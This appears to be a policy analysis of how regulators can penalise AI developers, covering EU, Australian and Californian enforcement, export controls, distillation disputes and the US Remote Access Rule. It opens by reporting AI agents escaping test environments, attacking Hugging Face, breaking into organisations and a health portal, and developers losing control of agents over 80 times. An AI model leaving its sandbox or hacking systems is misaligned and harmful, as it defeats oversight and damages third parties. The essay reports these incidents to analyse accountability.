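In July 2026, about 700 agents running on OpenAI models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days. Agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. On 30 July, the American developer Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during security tests. In June, another OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

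These incidents happened during the developers' own testing, research and data collection. None involved rented training runs, but they gave regulators their first serious occasion to use the new laws.

**Australia** had no AI safety law to enforce. OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach in August and emailed a general government address on 10 September, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays the BBC. The Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised an inquiry would examine criminal charges. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* later reported that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face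 consequences. The federal police, however, said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether a prosecutor could have brought a case.

The Australian government has since accepted all 18 of the inquiry's recommendations. It plans a regulator that can impose large penalties, and is considering making it an offence to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that the bill should reach parliament in 2027.

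**The European Union** had a law but had barely begun to enforce it. The duties on providers had applied since August 2025, but the power to fine began only days after the Hugging Face attack became public (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what happened in July. The Commission could more easily penalise a failure to fix the problem or report it properly after 2 August.

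Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts some research, and at least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released. According to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission's best argument is probably that the companies assessed and controlled the risks of their models badly.

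So far the Commission has asked questions, sending its first formal requests under the Act in late August. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January.

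**In the United States**, California was the first state to sue over the attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the start of October and sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and SB 53 is not the main basis of the case. The older laws let Bonta seek more than a fine. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders on how OpenAI tests its models.

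What that last sum comes to depends on how the court counts. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But the court might count misleading statements to the public instead. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation, because the company had sent out so many misleading communications. (An appeal court reduced the total to $302 million.)

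A company that has to surrender its profits when caught loses its gain as well as the fine, so the condition for deterrence becomes p × (F + G) > G, where p is the probability of being caught, F is the fine and G is the gain. Any fine would be enough if the company were certain to be caught, but if p is one quarter, the fine still has to be more than three times the gain.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. Before California sued, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă*, citing Reuters, describes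 it as the first official American enforcement investigation into the dangers of autonomous agents. Iowa's attorney general also leads a group of 15 states that are questioning OpenAI.

By early December 2026, no regulator had announced a penalty for any of these incidents, and the Commission had not announced a fine on any model provider under the AI Act. (Soares mentions an €890 million EU fine on Google, which develops models, but that fine was for breaching a law on digital markets.) Four months is a short time for such a case, so the absence of fines is only weak evidence that none will come.

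The incidents are better evidence about detection. OpenAI took about two months to notice the Medicare breach, and according to California's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen told ECO that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If the developer doesn't know about a breach, the regulator has little chance of finding it, and p is low.

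When the developer does know, the penalties can discourage it from telling anyone. Suppose that an incident costs it F once regulators find out, and that hiding the incident adds a further penalty R. The developer saves money by reporting only if

F < p × (F + R)

With a one-in-five chance of discovery, R has to be more than four times F. Regulators can raise R, raise p through audits like those in Illinois, or reduce F for companies that come forward. Australia intends to give some protection to companies that report promptly. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asks the EU to raise p by building the capacity to verify what developers declare, including how much computing power they use.

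### Collecting a fine from a developer abroad

A regulator that proves a breach may still not collect the fine. European data-protection authorities have had this problem with Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition service from billions of photographs copied from the internet. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Dutch authority announced a €30.5 million fine in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in October 2025, said the authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

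A regulator can seize property only on its own territory or with another country's help. Clearview said it had no place of business and no customers in the EU, which left no office, bank account or unpaid invoice there to seize. To collect in the United States, the Dutch authority would need an American court to enforce the fine. American courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes, but by long-standing rule they don't enforce other countries' penal laws, and state statutes on foreign money judgments generally exclude fines. The probability p in the deterrence condition is therefore close to zero, so a larger fine would add little deterrence.

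The Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that they could be fined for using Clearview, and said it would investigate whether the company's directors were personally liable. The first approach works only if the company has local customers, and the second only if its directors travel to Europe or own something there.

The Commission could probably collect fines from OpenAI or Anthropic, because both have European subsidiaries and paying customers. A Chinese developer that trains on rented chips in Malaysia and lets anyone download the resulting model may have no more assets in Europe than Clearview did. The AI Act requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, so the Commission would have someone to contact, but there may still be no money to seize.

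A regulator can penalize a developer by excluding it from a market, without having to collect a payment. Suppose the invented developer earns a fifth of its $20 billion annual revenue in the EU, or about $333 million a month. Two months of exclusion would cost it $667 million in revenue, more than the largest possible fine, and the loss would grow until it complied. The loss of profit would be smaller, since the developer would save the cost of serving those customers. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to correct a fault to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

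Italy's data-protection authority has used privacy law against two AI developers. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. The authority did not impose its €15 million fine until December 2024. In January 2025 it issued a similar order against DeepSeek, which had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores, but some users could still reach the service through its website.

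The two cases suggest that exclusion works best on a developer that wants to return to the market. It works less well on downloadable models, because copies already on European computers keep running after the developer withdraws the original. A developer whose customers are all in China has no European sales to lose, although it may still depend on foreign suppliers for its chips.

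## How do trade blacklists and sanctions reach a foreign developer?

The United States can hurt a Chinese developer that has no American assets by cutting off its supplies. Under current US law, it can put the developer on the Entity List, and suppliers then risk fines or prison if they deliver to it without a licence.

### Getting onto the Entity List, and off it

A department on the End-User Review Committee first proposes a listing. Commerce chairs the committee. Defense, Energy and State are regular members, and the Treasury sometimes takes part. The committee can add a company by majority vote. Its members need only reasonable cause, and the facts behind it may be classified.

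The company usually learns of its listing when it becomes public. Export-control law exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security from the normal duty to announce a proposed rule and invite comments, according to the agency's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The same statute bars the usual lawsuit asking a judge to strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary. Constitutional claims remain possible, but a foreign company with no presence in the United States has few constitutional rights.

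The committee's vote has no effect until Commerce publishes the listing, which it has recently been slow to do. In 2025 the committee approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but Commerce had still not published those decisions by June 2026, according to *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources. The sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, its longest pause in more than a decade.

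If that account is right, DeepSeek's absence from the list doesn't mean officials thought the evidence was weak. The list would also be a weaker deterrent, because whether a company is listed can depend on trade talks it has no part in.

A published entry gives the company's name, its known addresses and aliases, the goods that need a licence (usually everything under US export jurisdiction, including office software) and how BIS will judge applications. Suppliers anywhere in the world then have to check their customers against the list. They need a licence whether the listed company is the buyer, the final user or a middleman, and they lose most of the exceptions that normally let routine goods ship without one. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State on each application. For most Chinese entries it applies a presumption of denial, so the applicant has to show why the shipment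 should be approved anyway.

A listed company can ask the committee to remove it. BIS estimates that a request takes 15 hours, which can't include much more than the paperwork. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so one department can block it, and the company has no appeal. Some requests succeed. BIS listed Sandvine, a Canadian network-equipment company, in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products for censorship, and removed it that October after it pulled out of dozens of countries. BIS also removed one Chinese organisation in November 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

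An AI developer listed for helping China's army would find this harder. It could drop its military customers, but it couldn't show that the army would never use its models, especially if anyone could download them.

### How the list covers chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. BIS claims authority over a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, even if it never enters the United States, through the foreign direct product rule. The rule has several versions. Each has a test for how the product was made, and most add a test for where it is going or who will receive it.

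A product meets the production test if it comes directly from certain US technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment does. Advanced chips easily meet it because their designers use American design software and the factories use American machines for etching, coating and inspection. One version of the rule applies worldwide to chips that also exceed the performance thresholds, so BIS can require a licence whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List.

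Footnote 4 is a mark that BIS can put next to a company's name on the list. It brings a much wider range of foreign-made products under US control when the supplier knows the marked company will buy, receive or use them. BIS created it in October 2022 and first applied it to 28 Chinese organisations involved in supercomputing.

Experts disagree about how much the footnote matters. When BIS listed the data-centre company Megaspeed without the footnote in November 2026, the former White House export-control official Chris McGuire said the listing would barely affect its purchases of Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, published by Tom's Hardware, takes the opposite view because the worldwide version of the rule already puts advanced chips under US control. Tom's Hardware seems to be right about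 those chips, since the listing means BIS will presume it should refuse a licence for them.

McGuire's objection applies more strongly to less powerful chips. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party names Nvidia's L20 and L2 as chips that Chinese companies can lawfully buy. An L20 has about an eighth of an H100's TPP, but a developer can buy many of them. If such a chip comes from Taiwan and no other US rule covers it, a listing without Footnote 4 may not stop the sale.

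Even with the footnote, the control depends on the manufacturer knowing its customer. TSMC made nearly three million computing chiplets (small chips that a designer combines into a larger processor) for the Chinese company Sophgo. The chiplets ended up with Huawei, which had been under strict US controls since 2020. The House committee reports that TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion.

### Subsidiaries, owners and headquarters

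Until BIS changed its approach in 2025, an Entity List entry covered only the company it named, so a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity could keep buying from US suppliers. BIS listed Inspur Group, China's largest server maker, in 2023, but TechRepublic reports that Intel and IBM were soon dealing with its subsidiaries again. One of these, Inspur Electronic Information, moved its registered address to a site about two kilometres from its parent's. In March 2025 BIS listed six Inspur subsidiaries, saying they helped develop AI and supercomputers for customers close to China's military industry.

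Six months later BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, also called the 50% rule, which automatically extends a listing to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that BIS adds the stakes together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the rule covers the third even though the listed company's indirect share is only a quarter.

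An affiliate takes on the strictest restrictions that apply to any of its listed owners. If one of those owners is subject to a foreign direct product rule, the affiliate is too, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). A supplier that knows the affiliate has a listed shareholder, but doesn't know the size of the stake, must find out or apply for a licence.

The rule isn't in force. BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but four days earlier BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, when the extended truce also ends. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) warns that the rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. BIS estimated that the first year's suspension would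 spare exporters 245 licence applications. That estimate leaves out sales that suppliers would have abandoned without applying.

The Affiliates Rule would also miss some of the companies that inspired it. Inspur Group owns only about a third of Inspur Electronic Information, so BIS would still have had to list that company by name. After BIS listed Sugon in 2019, former Sugon executives founded Nettrix, another server maker that BIS listed in March 2025. The rule does not cover a company founded by a listed company's former executives if the listed company owns less than half of it.

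A separate control on advanced chips depends on where a company has its headquarters. BIS introduced it in late 2023 and later moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, so exporters were unsure whether the control still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in guidance described by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company itself is in Singapore. The guidance let legitimate data-centre operators keep using and repairing chips they already had, until further notice.

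A Chinese developer's wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence for advanced Nvidia chips whether or not anyone has listed its parent, but it can ordinarily buy American office software without one. If BIS listed the parent tomorrow, the subsidiary could still buy the software without a licence, but it would need one once the Affiliates Rule returned.

### What a listing does to a developer, and what other sanctions would add

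Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.AI, was the first leading Chinese language-model developer on the list. BIS added it in January 2025, alleging that its research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and wouldn't substantially affect its business. In March 2025 BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, over models and chips that BIS said were meant for military use, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*.

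A trade blacklisting does little to restrict a developer's finances. Zhipu, which is blacklisted, raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It also kept releasing models, which Americans can legally download and use.

The headquarters test already covers advanced chips for every Chinese developer, which further reduces what a listing adds. For AI hardware, a listing mainly affects chips that BIS might otherwise approve. BIS now reviews sales of some chips to China case by case, including Nvidia's H200, and the House committee reports that Beijing approved H200 purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, none of which is on the Entity List. A listed developer would normally face a presumption of denial for the H200. It would also need licences for ordinary servers, software and spare parts subject to US export rules.

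| Measure | What it blocks | What the developer can still do | Use against Chinese AI organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Supply of US-controlled goods, software and technology without a licence | Raise money and offer its models, even to Americans | Zhipu, the Beijing Academy, Inspur subsidiaries |
| Asset freeze | Property in American hands and nearly all dealings with Americans | Deal with people who need neither dollars nor American customers | Available under several laws |
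| Procurement ban | Purchase or use by government bodies | Sell to everyone else | DeepSeek, on devices of some US states |
| Ban on models | Downloading, hosting or selling the models in the United States | Operate abroad | No general federal ban by mid-November 2026 |

An asset freeze is far harsher than a trade blacklisting. The president can order one under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Americans must then stop almost all dealings with the target, including payments. Foreign banks usually stop too, because they could lose access to dollars. A Chinese developer with no American assets could still lose investors, cloud contracts and overseas customers.

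A 2015 executive order lets the Treasury freeze the assets of those who steal trade secrets by cyber-enabled means. A newer law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, lets the president choose from sanctions that include asset freezes and export restrictions. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that the United States first used this law against Chinese companies on 19 October 2026, when it penalised five over the alleged theft of secrets about Google's AI technology. China's commerce ministry rejected the allegation and attributed Chinese AI companies' progress to investment in research.

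A procurement ban is easier to justify, since a government may decide what runs on its own machines. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Such bans may do little harm to a developer that gives its model away, unless private companies follow the government's example.

Banning the models outright would raise a legal problem that the other measures mostly avoid. The 1977 act does not let a president restrict imports of information or informational materials, and federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 to block an attempted ban on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. A developer's published model might also count as informational material, though no court has decided this. Congress could override the exception with a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024, but copies already on American computers would keep working. A source at a Chinese laboratory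 suggested that lawmakers might therefore make it illegal to download and deploy the models, according to Business Standard (2026).

### Fines and prison for breaking export controls

A wilful violation of US export controls carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and an individual can also be imprisoned for up to 20 years. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, up to about $374,000 per violation (at the 2025 rate) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. BIS can also bar the offender from exporting US-controlled goods, which would be worse than a fine for many technology companies.

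Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, settled one of the largest recent cases in July 2025. It agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million for using front organisations to supply China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015. The payment was roughly three times Cadence's sales in the case, which came to about $45 million.

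The House committee complains that such penalties are a "tolerable cost of doing business". The civil maximum of twice the transaction value gives it some support. If the seller keeps a share *m* of the price as profit, the earlier condition for deterrence becomes

p × 2 × price > m × price, or p > m / 2

If the maximum fine is twice the sale price, a reseller that keeps 10% of the price as profit is deterred when its chance of paying the fine is above 5%, while a software company that keeps 90% is deterred only when the chance is above 45%. The fine is therefore weakest as a deterrent for the companies with the most valuable technology, though the threat of prison and of losing the right to export makes up some of the difference.

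These penalties rarely fall on the developer itself, and the sanctions work mainly by making suppliers afraid to deal with it. BIS can charge a foreign company with causing a violation, but it would have the same trouble collecting from a company in Beijing that European regulators have had collecting from Clearview.

### Accusations of copying and the bills to punish it

Some American officials and companies want to use the same tools against developers that train on the outputs of American models. According to the House committee, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of making more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges and named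 Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among those responsible. OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of similar conduct.

The US government has backed the companies. In July Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September three American security agencies called the copying "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

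Moonshot denied that copying explained Kimi K3's performance and credited changes to the model's architecture. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model in 2025, the company said it hadn't trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the web text its base model learned from included AI-written answers.

The accusations and the denials can both be partly true. If an average exchange produced 1,000 tokens (an assumption), 200 million exchanges would yield 200 billion tokens, split among several developers. That total is 2% of the 10 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a training run. It is too little to train a model from scratch but plenty for post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines how the model handles particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (2026) that blocking the copying would mainly affect post-training.

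The number of exchanges indicates how heavily someone queried the original model, and the false accounts suggest that they had something to hide, but neither shows how much the resulting model improved. The figures also come from companies that compete with the accused. A government could reasonably penalise the fraud on this evidence, but it would need more evidence to claim that a model like Kimi K3 is mostly stolen.

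The main proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would require the government to identify, within 180 days, the foreign companies responsible for model theft, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283*, and the State Department would publish their names. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to decide whether to put them and their majority-owned affiliates on the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The bill's text treats training that respects a model owner's terms as legitimate research.

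BIS can already list companies without the bill. The House committee has asked it to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax under the power it used against Zhipu. The bill would add public naming and a deadline, but Commerce could still decide against a listing, so the bill might not overcome the reluctance that kept DeepSeek off the list.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026 (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026) by a vote of 43 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). In June, a version of the text went to the House Rules Committee as a proposed amendment to another bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). No company had been listed for copying by mid-October, according to Zhou (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill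 (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

Since Kimi K3 came out in July, Washington has also discussed restricting Chinese open models, which anyone can download. Nvidia opposes restrictions and has a commercial reason to, since American businesses that run cheap Chinese models still need chips. Smaller American companies would lose most from a ban because they use these models to save money. Congress has so far preferred a milder approach. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

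## What happens to a data centre that sells computing power to restricted companies?

The Entity List stops deliveries to a named company, but a developer that rents chips abroad doesn't take delivery of them. The Remote Access Rule therefore restricts the data centre. Under the new section 744.24 of the US export regulations, a supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

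An operator that takes on restricted companies as customers after its chips arrive also needs a licence. If it serves them without one, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine it, put it on the Entity List or refuse it more chips. An operator with no American assets has little reason to fear the fine, but it can't stay in business for long without new chips.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

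National Law Review has worked out how much hardware it takes to exceed the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The figure of about 330 chips in VOA's report on the rule matches the B200. An operator can rent out fewer B300s before it needs a licence, because the B300's speed on 4-bit numbers gives it a higher rating. But developers mostly train models with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and the B300 is about as fast as the B200 on those.

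To see how long a cluster at the threshold would need for a frontier run, divide its TPP by the bit length. For training with 16-bit numbers, that gives

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷

If the cluster runs at 40% of that peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds

which is about ten and a half years. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve the time, but the chips would still be obsolete before the run ended. A developer that wanted to finish in 90 days with 16-bit numbers would need about 43 times the threshold, or some 14,000 B200s.

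In 90 days, the same cluster can train a model with 40 billion parameters on about 10 trillion tokens, which would be useful but far from the frontier. Section 744.24 covers any use of the chips, including running a model without training one, with an exception for recommender systems. A Chinese bank that runs a finished chatbot on 400 rented B200s is therefore over the limit. The threshold measures capacity rather than hours of use, so on its face it applies whether the bank rents the chips for a week or for three years.

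WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it said it wants its controls on remote access to match those on physical shipments, and by that standard the threshold is generous. A Chinese company can't buy even one H100 for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it can rent up to 757 there if it isn't the site's main user.

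Both views make sense given the threshold's purpose. A limit of 12 million TPP suits the broad aim of restricting how much advanced computing power of any kind Chinese companies can use. If the US government only wanted to stop frontier training, it could have set the threshold dozens of times higher and left most of these customers alone.

### Which sites and customers count towards the threshold

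An operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital, so an operator that runs 200 B200s in Johor and 200 in Bangkok as one pool for Chinese customers provides 14.4 million TPP. As worded, the rule also seems to combine the access of all restricted companies at a site, so four Chinese customers with 100 chips each would count as 400 chips.

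A Chinese company could instead rent 300 B200s from each of ten unrelated operators. If it trained one model across all ten sites, it would have to connect them, and BIS could argue that they were linked. But if it ran ten separate experiments, or served a chatbot from ten places, the sites wouldn't need to be connected. The company would have 3,000 chips without any operator exceeding the threshold. The rule is therefore better at restricting one large training run than many small jobs, even though its threshold is low enough to cover small jobs at a single site.

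Section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States. It applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and National Law Review points out that chips installed in Texas have never left the United States. A Chinese company that needs a licensed operator in Johor could rent the same chips in Dallas without triggering the section. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt.

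According to Holland & Knight, BIS says in the preamble to the rule that computing power "for" a restricted company includes power used by tenants that train models for the company, take part in such training or provide models to it. Including tenants that only provide models is hard to defend. Suppose a French developer rents 400 B200s in Norway, trains a model for European hospitals and later sells a copy to a Chinese company. Under a literal reading of the preamble, the Norwegian operator would need a licence, even though the training would have happened without the Chinese sale. A preamble explains a regulation but isn't part of its binding text, so a court might read "for" more narrowly.

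American controls usually don't apply to a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up only a small share of its value. Section 744.24 removes that allowance when someone in the supply chain knows that the product is going to a data centre covered by the rule, so a server maker in Taiwan can't avoid the licence requirement by combining Nvidia chips with enough local components.

### What suppliers and operators have to find out

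Chip sellers must now look into the customers of any foreign data centre they supply. BIS expects the seller to obtain the operator's customer checks, including whether people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control any customer. It also expects the seller to be able to hand this information over, and counts missing information against the seller.

The checks have to cover more companies than the licence requirement does. Suppose a Chinese investment fund owns 20% of a Singaporean company whose parent is also Singaporean. The company isn't restricted under the definition, but the operator has to discover the shareholding, and the seller then has to decide what it means. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be extending "ultimate parent" from ownership to control. BIS says it wants to stop companies escaping the rule by spinning off subsidiaries or restructuring,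 and a check limited to majority owners would miss many such arrangements. A cautious seller might avoid every data centre with partly Chinese-owned customers.

Sellers that deliver covered chips without a licence must also warn the recipient in writing that it will need BIS approval if it later uses them to exceed the threshold for restricted companies, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). They must keep a record of the notice. The notice mainly helps enforcement, because an operator that received it will find it hard to claim it didn't know about the rule. Operators that installed their chips before 19 November 2026 have received no such warning, although the rule applies to them too.

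### The exception for recommender systems

The exception for commercial recommender systems covers tools that rank, filter or suggest products, services or content based on what users do and buy, or on the items' features. Anyone relying on it has to report the restricted company's name, the TPP provided and the checks carried out.

The definition excludes any system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software, or that contains a model that does. A Chinese video company could rent 1,000 B200s to recommend videos to its users. It would lose the exception if it also used those chips to train a chatbot, and perhaps if its recommender used a language model to summarise each video first. As developers build language models into more of their products, fewer recommenders are likely to qualify.

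It is also hard to check whether a customer is keeping to the exception. Recommenders and language models can run on the same chips, and an operator that doesn't inspect its customers' software largely has to rely on what they say they are running. The report gives BIS a name and a quantity to investigate but doesn't prove what the chips computed.

### An operator that acquires a Chinese customer later

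Suppose a fictional Malaysian company, Tebrau Compute, buys 1,000 B200s from a local reseller and installs them in Johor in September 2026. The chips have a combined TPP of 36 million. At first all its customers are Malaysian, so section 744.24 doesn't require a licence.

| Date | New customer | B200s that count towards the threshold | TPP | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
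| March 2027 | A Chinese retailer, for a customer-service chatbot | 300 | 10.8 million | No |
| May 2027 | A Singaporean software company, training a model for a Chinese bank | 340 | 12.24 million | Yes |

In May, Tebrau starts using the chips in a way that requires a licence under the rule. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer, although the chips never move. Tebrau is responsible for the transfer even though it played no part in exporting the chips. If it knows about the Chinese bank, or is aware of a high probability that the model is for a Chinese bank, it has to get a licence before the Singaporean company starts. BIS will review the application case by case, with no presumption for or against approval.

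Tebrau could more easily persuade its customers to make do with 333 chips between them, which is 12,000 TPP under the threshold. Complying costs an operator like this almost nothing. But without a licence, an operator whose 1,000 chips all serve Chinese companies would have to take 667 of them away from its customers and find someone else to rent them.

If Tebrau continues anyway, it breaks American law but not necessarily Malaysian law. But it will need a licence to get newer chips, because BIS now restricts nearly all deliveries of advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries unless the recipient has an American parent. BIS can refuse that licence because of Tebrau's existing customers, and it could also put Tebrau on the Entity List.

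### The deadline of 17 February 2027

Operators that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies before the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS doesn't define "significant", but it apparently means more than 12 million TPP. The operator must hold the licence by the deadline, so if it applies in December and BIS takes three months to decide, it will be too late.

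It isn't clear what the licence would permit. WilmerHale notes that BIS hasn't identified which prohibition the licence would exempt the operator from. Section 744.24 requires licences for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. An operator that keeps serving the customers it had in October 2026 does none of these, because nothing has crossed a border and neither the use nor the user of the chips has changed.

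BIS may not need a prohibition to make the threat effective. It already decides whether many operators can buy new chips, and it can list a foreign company without proving a violation. An operator that misses the deadline may therefore be unable to buy the next generation of hardware, even if it has a good legal argument that it did nothing wrong.

### Does BIS have the authority?

Congress wrote American export law for things that cross borders. In 2009, BIS advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations. Cloud computing power did not count as an export for nearly twenty years, according to an article on Mondaq.

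BIS now avoids part of this difficulty by regulating the chips instead of the service. How well that works depends on the situation:

- **A new delivery.** BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use the goods, for example in missiles or nuclear weapons. Refusing to let a chip go to a data centre because of who will rent it is a similar kind of control, and BIS is on firm ground here.
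- **Installed chips with a new customer.** Congress's Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. BIS can argue that serving a Chinese developer is a new end use. An operator could reply that it is still the chips' end user and is still using them to rent out computing power, as it always has.
- **Installed chips with the same customers.** Here BIS has the weakest case, since it has neither a delivery nor a change of use to regulate.

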